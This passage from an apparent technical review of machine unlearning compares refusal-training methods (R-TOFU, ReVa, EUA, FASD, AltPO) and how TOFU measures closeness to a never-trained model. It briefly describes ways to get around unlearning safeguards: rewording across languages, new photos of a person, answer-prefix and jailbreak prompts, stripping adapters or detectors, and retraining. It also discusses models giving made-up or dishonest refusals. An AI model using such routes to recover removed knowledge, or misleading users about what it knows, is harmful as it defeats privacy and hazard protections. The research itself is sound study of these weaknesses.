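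Some recent language models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning, or *trace*, can contain the forgotten fact. A user who can read the trace can see the fact even if the final answer is a refusal. The trace can also lead the model back to the old answer, because the model predicts each step partly from the earlier ones.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, extended TOFU with reasoning traces and taught them to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then compared three styles of refusal:

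- In an *answer refusal*, only the final answer becomes "I don't know". Training leaves the trace out of the loss.
- In a *direct refusal*, "I don't know" replaces both the trace and the answer.
- In a *reasoned refusal*, the trace considers the question, becomes hesitant and ends without reaching an answer.

The overall score is the plain average of three others. Usefulness covers retained authors, real authors and world facts. Answer forgetting measures how little the final answer resembles the original in wording and meaning. Reasoning forgetting does the same for the trace by matching each original step with the most similar new one, so that reordering the steps doesn't count as forgetting. It also includes GPT-4o's rating of how much of the answer the trace gives away. These are the scores for forgetting 1% of the authors:

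| Style | Usefulness | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 0.6949 | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.4818 |
| Answer refusal | 0.6790 | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.5597 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.6037 | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6045 |

The average overstates how well the answer refusal worked. That model almost never gave the old answer as its final answer, but its trace still contained nearly all of the forgotten material. Since one leak is enough to reveal a fact, the lower of the two forgetting scores is a better measure. The reasoned refusal leads by more on that score, with 0.53 compared with 0.34 for the direct refusal and 0.08 for the answer refusal. The answer refusal was also the least useful of the three on retained questions.

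The reasoned refusal's advantage shrank as the forget set grew. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, the reasoned refusal averaged 0.476 and the answer refusal 0.474. At 10%, the reasoned refusal fell to 0.400, while gradient ascent applied only to the traces scored up to 0.457.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models with their reasoning cut short or left out. Answers that had seemed forgotten sometimes came back, including in the model trained on direct refusals. The hesitant trace is therefore a learned pattern, not a sign that the model looked for the fact and failed to find it, and the model may still produce the fact when it skips the trace.

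### Refusals in other languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals trained in one language hold in others by translating TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts about TOFU's authors in one language. They then used DPO in the same or another language, with "I don't know" as the preferred reply, to remove 1% of those authors, and asked the model about them. A second model checked whether each reply had the same meaning as the true answer.

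The table shows the score in the language in which the model had learned the facts, and how many points it lost after refusal training in each language:

| Facts learned in | Score before | English refusals | Chinese refusals | German refusals | Russian refusals | Turkish refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
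| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Refusal training worked almost perfectly in the language used for both learning and unlearning. Training the model to refuse in English carried over partly to German and Turkish, which also use the Latin script, but hardly to Russian and not at all to Chinese. The transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other. Refusal training in English lowered the German score by 41 points, while refusal training in German lowered the English score by only 17.

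In the Turkish row, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet English refusals more than halved its Turkish score. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a question in either language activates much the same internal representation, but that the model has trouble expressing the answer in a language other than the one it learned the facts in. As evidence, they report that a model taught in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English.

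Their measurements of the network's activations are consistent with this explanation. Refusal training left the early and middle layers mostly unchanged but altered the later ones, which turn a representation into words. Intervening on the activations, without retraining, recovered about half of the lost answers in Qwen and about 90% in a second model, Gemma 2 9B. Gradient ascent and NPO gave similar patterns, so the weakness isn't unique to refusal training. However, the models had learned these facts in a short extra round of training, and facts from the original training may behave differently.

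### Whether the model means it

All of these tests measure whether the model still gives the old answer. Gu and colleagues ask whether the refusal is honest. They define honest unlearning as leaving the model as useful and as honest as before on retained material. On forgotten material, the model should really have lost the knowledge, acknowledge this, and keep to the same position when asked again. By this definition, a model is dishonest if it confidently gives the forgotten answer, makes up a substitute, or says that it doesn't know and then drops the claim after a mild follow-up.

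None of the nine methods tested for removing hazardous biology knowledge met all the definition's requirements. The nine were IDK+AP, three methods that randomise or flatten the model's responses (including RMU), and five based on gradient ascent (including NPO).

The *rejection rate* is the share of open questions that the model refuses. Gu and colleagues detect refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a check on 4,000 replies, GPT-4.1-mini judged 88% of the detected refusals to be genuine. After each refusal, they ask the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" A refusal counts as stable if the model says yes or refuses again. Multiplying the rejection rate by the share of refusals that are stable gives the share of questions refused both times.

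On Zephyr-7B, IDK+AP had a fairly high rejection rate but also kept a high score on multiple-choice questions about the same material. The exact figures come from a second model with 8 billion parameters, which the paper identifies as Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another:

| Measure | Before unlearning (%) | After IDK+AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology | 71.1 | 70.7 |
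| Open questions refused | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Refusals that survived the second question | 94.1 | 35.5 |
| Open questions refused both times | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the model still had almost all of the knowledge that multiple-choice questions can detect. The extra refusals also did not last, since the share of questions the model refused twice was no higher than before unlearning.

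The low stability may also reflect the wording of the training replies. For this test, Gu and colleagues trained IDK+AP partly on replies such as "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism", which decline to answer without claiming ignorance. If such a model still has the knowledge, it can truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it is sure that it doesn't know. The accuracy figure is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than the stability figure. The 15% rejection rate is also low for a method meant to produce refusals, which suggests that the training carried over poorly to new questions.

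### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

As Gu and colleagues' test with shuffled options showed, some gradient-ascent models chose "I don't know" mainly because of its place in the list. A second check left the order alone but replaced "I don't know", the fifth option (E), with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that chooses E because it lacks the answer should stop choosing it. These are the results for the second model, where SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO:

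| Model | Chose E when it was "I don't know" (%) | Chose E when it was the irrelevant sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SimNPO | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| IDK+AP | 9.8 | 1.9 |

The content of the option made no difference with NPO and SimNPO. In the shuffled test, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

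IDK+AP had no such preference for E, but it didn't favor "I don't know" over the irrelevant sentence any more than the original model did. With shuffled options, it chose "I don't know" 22.4% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 19.6%, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. The original model's gap was 6.2 points (9.9% and 3.7%). Training the model to say "I don't know" in conversation evidently didn't teach it to select that answer from a list.

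### The case for refusal and the reply

Refusal has two advantages. A user who reads "I don't know" does not come away with a false belief about a medicine or a private person. The model also keeps most of its other abilities when the training includes a term like answer preservation. In Gu and colleagues' tests, IDK+AP lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one percentage point. But the share of cases in which Zephyr-7B followed instructions correctly fell from 99% to 27%, while the second model tested still followed them every time.

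One objection to training a model to refuse is that it changes the model's outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports the same problem for unlearning more generally, with sensitive content still present in the middle layers of models whose outputs no longer contained it. People can recover the hidden answers in several ways, some of which require access to the weights. This nearly rules out refusal for hazardous knowledge, because developers turned to unlearning out of concern that attackers get around refusals.

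For a private person's birthplace, the objection is weaker if only ordinary users of a hosted service are asking. Even then, the model may refuse in one format or language but answer in another, and a model that still contains the data might not satisfy a legal duty to erase it.

Some researchers would accept dishonest replies in order to remove a concept more thoroughly. Ye and colleagues' method redirects the model's internal representation of one person to that of another, so that the model answers questions about Stephen King using information about Donald Trump. They report that this works across question formats and produces natural replies. Gu and colleagues would class those replies as dishonest, because a made-up substitute misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance does.

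The wording of a refusal also matters when the model still has the knowledge, because "I don't know" is then false. "I can't discuss that" is true whether or not the model has forgotten anything. Most of the training lists don't distinguish between the two, and neither does a test that counts any refusal phrase as a success.

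## Erasing the knowledge and teaching refusal together

Refusal training can leave the old answer in the model, and suppression can leave an invented one in its place. Three methods from 2026 therefore treat removing the answer and choosing the reply as separate tasks. Chen and colleagues call the goal *honest ignorance*, meaning the model's replies about a forgotten subject match what it still knows. They set three conditions. In a forced choice, the model's ranking of the options should not reveal which one is true. In open conversation, the model should decline questions about forgotten material but answer the rest. Its other abilities should not change.

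The condition on ranking requires more than a low score. If training makes the model rank the true answer last among four options on every question, the model scores zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can score 100% by picking the option it ranks last.

### Aligning an RMU model with a refusal direction

RMU's random target removes most of the knowledge but leaves the model to make up a reply. Gu and colleagues built *ReVa* (refusal-vector alignment) on top of RMU by adding a second round of training with a vector associated with refusing.

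To find that vector, the researchers wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois, has in his brain. They told the RMU model to admit when it didn't know, recorded its activations just before each reply, and averaged them to get one vector $r$ for each layer. Training then uses RMU's forget loss with $r$ in place of the random vector.

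The forget set is plain text on the removed topic, and a retain loss on Wikipedia text protects the model's other abilities. Training uses no refusal sentences, so the model words its own refusals. The method worked best when it changed only part of layer 18 out of 32. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP, the refusal training with answer preservation.

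The table shows how often Zephyr-7B refused open questions on hazardous biology, and how often it refused both the question and a follow-up asking whether it was sure. BLUR is a variant of RMU with extra protection for retained abilities:

| Training | Refused (%) | Refused both times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
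| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

IDK+AP and ReVa made the RMU model refuse about equally often, but ReVa's refusals lasted better. Together, RMU and ReVa lowered multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.7% to 30.6% and the MMLU score by only one point. The resulting model followed instructions 95% of the time, compared with 87% after RMU and IDK+AP.

When Gu and colleagues kept rewording the question over a longer conversation, the model's refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. Since its accuracy was near chance, the model probably made up most of its later answers rather than leaking erased knowledge, but making up answers is the fault ReVa was meant to correct. The model also chose "I don't know" from a list of five options less than 10% of the time.

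ReVa had almost no effect on a model that had not first gone through RMU. Accuracy stayed at 64.7% and refusals reached only 2.4%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge has to be removed first. The result also implies that the erasure comes from RMU, so ReVa is unlikely to remove anything that RMU leaves behind.

### A flat response and a threshold

Gradient ascent lowers the score of one answer and lets the others rise. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, instead act on the scores of all candidate tokens together. Their method, *Energy-based Unlearning Alignment* (EUA), uses a quantity called *free energy*:

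$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the temperature $T$ is normally 1. They reason that a model with a ready answer gives some tokens high logits, which makes the energy strongly negative. Without such an answer, the energy should be higher and the probabilities flatter. An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the idea and a weakness in it:

| Logits | Probability of the first token | Free energy |
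|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −5.03 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 1, −3, −4, −4 | 0.97 | −1.03 |

The last row subtracts 4 from every logit in the first. All the probabilities stay the same, but the energy rises by 4. A model could therefore reach a high energy and still give the old answer with full confidence. In practice, training did remove the answers. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was trained to forget 5% of TOFU, the probability of the true answers fell from 0.99 to about 0.01.

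EUA takes its limits from the original model. At each position in an answer, it splits the logits into a higher and a lower half and computes the free energy of each half. For the first row, these are −5.02 and −0.69. The lower half sets the minimum energy $m_u$ for forgotten material, and the higher half sets the maximum $m_r$ for retained material. The loss penalises only violations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\max(m_u-E,\,0)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\max(E-m_r,\,0)^2\right]$$

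If the first row came from a forgotten answer, training would have to raise its energy from −5.03 to at least −0.69. Ordinary training on the retained answers continues at the same time.

The refusal comes from a separate program that runs when the model is in use. It averages the five highest token energies in each reply. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the typical limits, it replaces the reply with a prepared refusal. In the same test on TOFU, forgotten answers averaged −12.1 and retained ones −29.2. The threshold was −20.6, and the two groups did not overlap.

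Yang and colleagues compared EUA with other methods on several models. These are the scores out of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B after forgetting 10% of TOFU:

| Method | Erasure | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| NPO | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| DPO with refusals | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| EUA | 9.5 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

The last column favours EUA because GPT-4o, which judged the replies, was told to give top marks for relevance to refusals that mention the question, and nearly all of EUA's prepared refusals repeat it. WMDP avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. EUA and RMU both reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 26%, while its MMLU score fell from 59% to 53% with EUA and to 49% with RMU. EUA's gain is real but much smaller than the TOFU scores suggest.

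The prepared refusals also mostly cite copyright, privacy or policy instead of honestly saying that the model doesn't know. One begins, "If it were permitted, I'd help". That is false if the unlearning has worked, because the model no longer has the answer.

### Suppressing the answer while distilling a refusal

Chen and colleagues' method, *Forget-Aware Self-Distillation* (FASD), is for models that accept pictures as well as text. A user might show such a model a face and ask for the person's name. FASD trains a low-rank adapter and keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher.

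To remove the knowledge, the method applies a loss modelled on NPO only to the words that carry the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it makes "Jasper Norwood" less likely without disrupting the sentence's grammar. The model receives the true sentence up to each of these tokens, so suppression continues even when the model would already refuse on its own.

To teach the reply, FASD has the model write eight short answers to each question about the material to be forgotten. The frozen copy receives the same question, with an instruction that it has no information about this person and should reply only that it doesn't know. At every token of the model's answers, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Because the model wrote the answers itself, training covers the partial answers it actually produces, including those that leak part of a name.

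Those half-leaked names are why FASD needs a mask. The frozen copy still knows everything. If the model has written "The person's name is Jasper", the copy tends to continue with "Norwood" in spite of its instruction, and imitating it would teach the name again. FASD therefore sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin B]}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)}$$

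Here $B$ is the set of forbidden tokens. Suppose the copy gives "Norwood" a probability of 0.7, a comma 0.2 and a full stop 0.1. After masking, these become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The first token of the answer is always forbidden. Later tokens are forbidden only right after the earlier part of the answer, so fragments that also occur in ordinary words remain available.

For retained questions, the frozen copy receives the correct answer instead, and the model learns to imitate that. Training uses four retained examples for every forgotten one.

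### Results on invented people

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) introduced the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used. The benchmark has profiles of 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with 14 questions about each person, half of them with a picture. A separate test set contains reworded questions and pictures of the invented people's faces in new poses.

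The models first learned the profiles and then had to forget 5% of them. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy, where chance is 25%:

| Model | Method | Forget questions (%) | Test variants (%) | Retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 49.17 | 49.17 | 42.20 |
| | Gradient ascent | 41.67 | 44.17 | 39.66 |
| | NPO | 48.33 | 51.67 | 42.49 |
| | FASD | 1.67 | 7.50 | 43.97 |
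| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.67 | 60.83 | 59.79 |
| | Gradient ascent | 52.50 | 58.33 | 46.17 |
| | NPO | 54.17 | 60.00 | 54.80 |
| | FASD | 5.00 | 40.00 | 62.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 51.67 | 41.67 | 46.34 |
| | Gradient ascent | 49.17 | 42.50 | 40.93 |
| | NPO | 43.33 | 42.50 | 41.23 |
| | FASD | 19.17 | 35.83 | 42.16 |

FASD removed far more of the target knowledge than the baselines and did little harm to retained knowledge, except on LLaVA, where accuracy fell by four points. GPT-4o-mini also rated how well the replies to open questions stated that the information was unavailable. FASD scored between 4.4 and 5 out of 5, and NPO scored below 0.2.

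Chen and colleagues then left out one part of FASD at a time on the 8B model. In the forced choice, the model had to output a letter from A to D:

| Version | Forget questions (%) | Forced choice (%) | Retained people (%) | Refusals on retained questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0 | 15.8 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| No answer suppression | 42.5 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| No refusal training | 53.3 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
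| No mask | 16.7 | 21.7 | 57.0 | 0.4 |
| No retain loss | 3.3 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 64.2% in the forced choice. Suppressing the answer without refusal training reduced this only to 58.3%, so the part meant to erase the knowledge erased little of it by itself. Combining the two parts was much more effective than using either alone. They are less separate than the paper suggests, since refusal training evidently also affects which option the model prefers.

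The evidence for the mask is mixed. Accuracy on the forget questions was higher without it, as Chen and colleagues expected. But forced-choice accuracy was 21.7%, closer to chance than the full method's 15.8% and so arguably closer to their goal. The test had 120 questions, so the difference is only seven answers.

### Scores below chance

A model that had only lost the answers should get about a quarter of four-option questions right. FASD's scores of 1.67% and 5.00% are far below that, which could mean training taught the models to avoid the correct answer.

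Refusals explain much of the gap, because the ordinary test counts them as wrong. The 8B model replied exactly "I don't know" to 70% of the 120 forget questions. It gave other replies to at most 36 and got six right, or about 17% of those. The forced-choice test, which doesn't allow refusals, gives a similar result of 19 correct out of 120, or 15.8%. Random guessing would score that low only about 1% of the time, so the model probably still avoids correct answers to some extent.

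Chen and colleagues examined this by ranking the four options for each question by probability:

| Rank of the true answer | Original 8B model | After FASD |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 19 |
| Second | 31 | 36 |
| Third | 11 | 36 |
| Last | 1 | 29 |

The model ranked the true answer last about as often as chance would predict, so picking the lowest-ranked option would not help an attacker. Discarding the top option and guessing among the other three would succeed 28% of the time. When the researchers moved each option through all four positions, accuracy averaged 27.7%, so the original order seems to account for part of the low score.

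These results support the claim that FASD did not reverse the ranking in the 8B model. They don't show whether FASD reversed it in the 4B model, which had the lowest score (1.67%), because the researchers ran the ranking test only on the 8B model.

An even spread of ranks also doesn't mean the model is unsure. In the forced choice, the true answer was typically about 40 times less likely than the wrong option the model rated most likely. A model with no preference would make them almost equally likely. FASD's model spreads its mistakes across questions, but on a single question it may be confidently wrong when it can't refuse.

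A model trained both to forget and to refuse still conceals less knowledge than one trained only to refuse. Chen and colleagues told the original model to answer every forget question with "I don't know", and it complied every time. Its forced-choice accuracy was 43%. When they instead steered the original model's activations towards refusal, the accuracy was 46%.

### New pictures of the same people

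The clearest sign of leakage is the gap between 5% and 40% in the 8B model. The test variants concern the same people the model was meant to forget, so a model that had lost the facts should do no better than chance on them. The model scored 36 points above chance on these variants before unlearning and 15 points above afterwards, so it kept about two-fifths of its advantage.

The new poses are a more likely cause than the new wording. In another test, Chen and colleagues reworded the forget questions without changing the pictures, and accuracy stayed at 3.9%. Jailbreak instructions and starting the model's reply with "The correct answer is:" also failed. The model seems to have learned to withhold facts when it sees particular photographs. Real people appear in many photographs, so anyone with a different one of the same person may be able to get around that.

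The 4B model's answers to open questions suggest that it did no better, even though it scored only 7.5% on the test variants. After unlearning, the word overlap between its answers and the true ones fell from 0.60 to zero on the forget questions, but on the test variants it went from 0.32 to 0.35. Shared words don't prove that a reply contains the private fact, but a model that consistently refused would have scored close to zero on the variants too. The refusal therefore did not carry over to the new pictures and wording. The other two models showed the same pattern.

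ASRU, an earlier method that combines activation steering with reinforcement learning, has a smaller gap because it removes less knowledge. In its developers' tests on the 8B model, it scored 31% on the forget questions and 45% on the test variants.

### What an owner of the weights can undo

EUA is the only one of the three methods that needs a detector. The energy check and the prepared refusals are outside the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them and see the replies that EUA normally discards. Those replies would probably be mostly confabulation or gibberish rather than the removed facts, because the model assigns low probability to the true answers and scores near chance on WMDP.

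Retraining is a greater threat. Yang and colleagues retrained several unlearned models for one pass on the forgotten *Harry Potter* text. EUA's score for verbatim recall rose from 0 to 13 out of 100, compared with 28 for the best of the other methods and 69 for NPO. The original model scored 99.6. EUA also resisted two role-playing jailbreaks, but neither was designed to lower a reply's energy below the threshold.

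FASD has no detector to switch off, but if the developer distributes its adapter separately, a user can remove it and restore the original model. Chen and colleagues merged the adapter into the weights before testing, and a developer who releases the model would have to do the same. ReVa changes the weights directly, so it has no separate component to remove. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how much knowledge returns after retraining, so it is largely unknown how well ReVa and FASD resist someone who has the weights.

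### Ignorance and retraining

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model, and they object to the goal itself. They point out that a retrained model may not be uniformly uncertain. It may answer confidently from evidence in the remaining data, or make mistakes that follow a pattern. In the toy example, the reference model, which was never trained on the removed data, answers "I don't know" only 20% of the time and prefers wrong answer A to wrong answer B. A model trained to refuse and to have no preference among the answers would give users fewer false statements than the reference, but it would not behave like a model that had never seen the data.

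## The answer of a model that never learned the concept

Yoon and colleagues' objection to uniform ignorance assumes that an unlearned model should match the never-trained reference, including its mistakes. Matching that reference is also the most common definition of unlearning. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) uses this definition for machine learning in general, and Zhang and colleagues use it for language models. Developers seldom have such a reference, so they have to estimate its outputs.

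### Which model is the reference?

"Base distribution" could mean the output of a model retrained on everything except the forget set, or the output of the original model before the fine-tuning that added the data. Researchers can obtain both models on TOFU, because Llama 2 had no training data about the invented authors until Maini and colleagues fine-tuned it on them.

A pretrained model and a reference fine-tuned on the remaining authors answer differently. Llama 2 7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on the TOFU questions before fine-tuning and 0.98 after. The score before fine-tuning is probably that high because the true answers repeat much of the questions' wording. The reference has also learned that such questions have definite one-sentence answers, so it may be more likely to make one up. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala,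 Dorna and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of reference gave its own replies about the missing authors an average probability of 0.89. The model that had learned the true answers was only slightly more confident, at 0.99.

If a model learned a fact from its original web text rather than from later fine-tuning, there is usually no earlier version that has the model's abilities but lacks the fact. Retraining without that text is then the only exact way to get one. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original training of Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while its unlearning method took about one.

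Retraining doesn't give a unique answer either. Maini and colleagues point out that two models retrained with different random seeds may give the same forgotten answer different probabilities. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a related result for ridge regression, a simple linear model. If two models are trained on the same two batches of data in opposite orders, gradient ascent on the same forget set makes their behaviour diverge exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, at least one of them must be far from any single retrained target. A method that uses only the forget set therefore can't match retraining for every training history.

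### How TOFU tests closeness to the reference

TOFU has become, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Its test of forgetting compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a reference fine-tuned only on the retained authors. For a question $q$, the full formula is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

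where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer, the $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents stop long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase gives historical fiction as her "primary literary genre", and a wrong answer has the same sentence with "Romance". Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the true answer unusually likely.

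The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two models in the share of questions whose ratio falls below any given value. It responds to any difference between the two distributions, whereas a t-test compares only their averages. When Maini and colleagues compared a reference model with one that had learned all the authors, the p-value on questions about the 10% of authors to be forgotten was about $2\times10^{-19}$.

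A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one, especially with a small forget set. TOFU's 1% task has 40 questions, and by the usual approximation any gap of up to about 0.30 passes at the 0.05 level. With the 400 questions of the 10% task, the limit is about 0.10. For a model that had unlearned nothing, Mekala and colleagues report p-values of $2\times10^{-4}$ on the 1% task and $2\times10^{-20}$ on the 10% task. A method that passes only on the 1% task, which covers two authors, may therefore still be far from the reference. This applies to the p-value of 0.99 that *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports for the 1% task, although that method also had the ROUGE scores closest to the reference's on the two larger tasks.

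The test also uses only the probabilities the model assigns to sentences fixed in advance. It doesn't evaluate the text the model generates, so a model that produces gibberish can pass.

### Estimating the reference with a better-informed model

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. For each word of the books, they asked what a model that had never read them would have predicted, which they call the *generic prediction*. Training a model to know less is hard, but training it to know more is easy. They therefore trained a copy further on the books and looked at which words became more likely. With $v$ standing for the logits of all candidate tokens, the estimate is

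$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\,(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula penalises only tokens whose logits rose. The researchers used $\alpha=5$. Here is an example with invented logits for the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are":

| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic |
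|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| a | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 6.0 |

The word "a" now has the highest logit and becomes the training label. Gradient ascent on "Ron" would at first have made "Hermione" the most likely word. In practice, the edited model completed this sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon".

The formula fails when extra training doesn't raise the right logits. The baseline may already give "Ron" almost all the probability, or the reinforced model may have learned the scene so well that it moves probability from "Ron" to "Hermione", in which case the formula makes "Ron" even more likely. Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second technique. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest generic replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They run the original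 model on the passage with these replacements and use its predictions in place of the baseline logits in the formula. They then train the model to make the resulting predictions on the *original* passage.

Swapping names can produce contradictions. In a passage where Harry introduces himself, the model would learn to continue "Harry went up to him and said" with "my name is Jon". The researchers reduced these contradictions by leaving out a name's later appearances in the same block of text and lowering the logits of replacement names already used.

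The change in the model's predictions after "Harry Potter studies" was gradual:

| Next word | Original model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| at | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| law | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These continuations are plausible for an unknown person. But each label is only the most likely generic token, so the model doesn't learn how a reference model would distribute probability across tokens. The edited model ends up assigning "the" a higher probability than the original model assigned to any word.

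The model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to sentences, fell from 57.7% to 55.7%. Using the reinforced model alone didn't work on simple prompts, and swapping names alone reached the same familiarity score but damaged general ability more. The edited model retained some knowledge of the books. It still completed a sentence about a wizarding insult with "Mudblood", and when asked for fictional schools it listed Hogwarts but attributed it to an invented "Harry Hex" series. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply by another researcher, describes Harry Potter as harder to remove than the original paper reported.

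The deeper problem with the evidence is that there was no Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter to compare against. The experiment shows that the edited model rarely mentions the books, but not that its answers resemble those of such a reference model. When asked who Harry Potter is, the edited model replied that he "is a British actor, writer, and director". A model that had never seen the name in training might give a similar answer or a very different one.

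### Training on several wrong answers

Mekala and colleagues have the model write its own false answers in a method called *alternate preference optimization* (AltPO). They prompt the model with a question to be forgotten and its true answer, and ask for a plausible answer with different facts. They use five false answers per question to keep the model from memorising one. They then train the model with the DPO loss from refusal training, using a false answer in place of the refusal, which makes the false answer more likely and the true one less likely. At the same time, they continue ordinary training on the retained questions.

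Because TOFU's test ignores the model's actual replies, the researchers added two checks. In the first, a classifier scores each reply for gibberish, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the scores with the reference's. In the second, GPT-4o mini judges whether a reply is sensible and consistent with the question. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after forgetting 10% of TOFU:

| Model | p-value, truth ratio | p-value, gibberish | Sensible replies (%) |
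|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 100 |
| NPO | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 86 |
| Never-trained reference | 1 | 1 | 100 |

NPO easily passes TOFU's test, although four-fifths of its replies make no sense or contradict the question. AltPO's remaining faults are mostly small changes to people's names.

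Training a model to give a new answer isn't enough to make it forget the old one. When the researchers trained on false answers without also lowering the probability of the true ones, the truth-ratio p-value stayed below $10^{-11}$. They note that this version closely resembles Eldan and Russinovich's training, which is a reason to doubt that the Harry Potter model forgot as much as its replies suggest.

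The number of false answers also matters:

| False answers per question | p-value, truth ratio | Model's confidence in its replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Never-trained reference | 1 | 0.89 |

Mekala and colleagues treat low confidence as an advantage because other software could then filter out doubtful replies, but it is an error if the goal is to match the reference. Using one false answer gives almost the right confidence but the worst truth ratios, while using five gives the best truth ratios but too little confidence. None of the settings matches the reference on both measures.

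The false answers can also come from a model that never learned the facts. When the version of Llama 2 7B from before the TOFU fine-tuning wrote them, the p-value was 0.71 and 94% of replies were sensible. This avoids the risk of leaving in part of the true answer, which a model might do when rewriting it, and is a practical use for the second kind of base distribution. It is only possible when an earlier version of the model, or another model, lacks the facts.

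### A teacher with blurred attention

Zare Zade and colleagues estimate the target by damaging the original model slightly. In a language model, *attention* determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score $a_i$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The *attention-smoothing* teacher divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first:

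$$w_i=\frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

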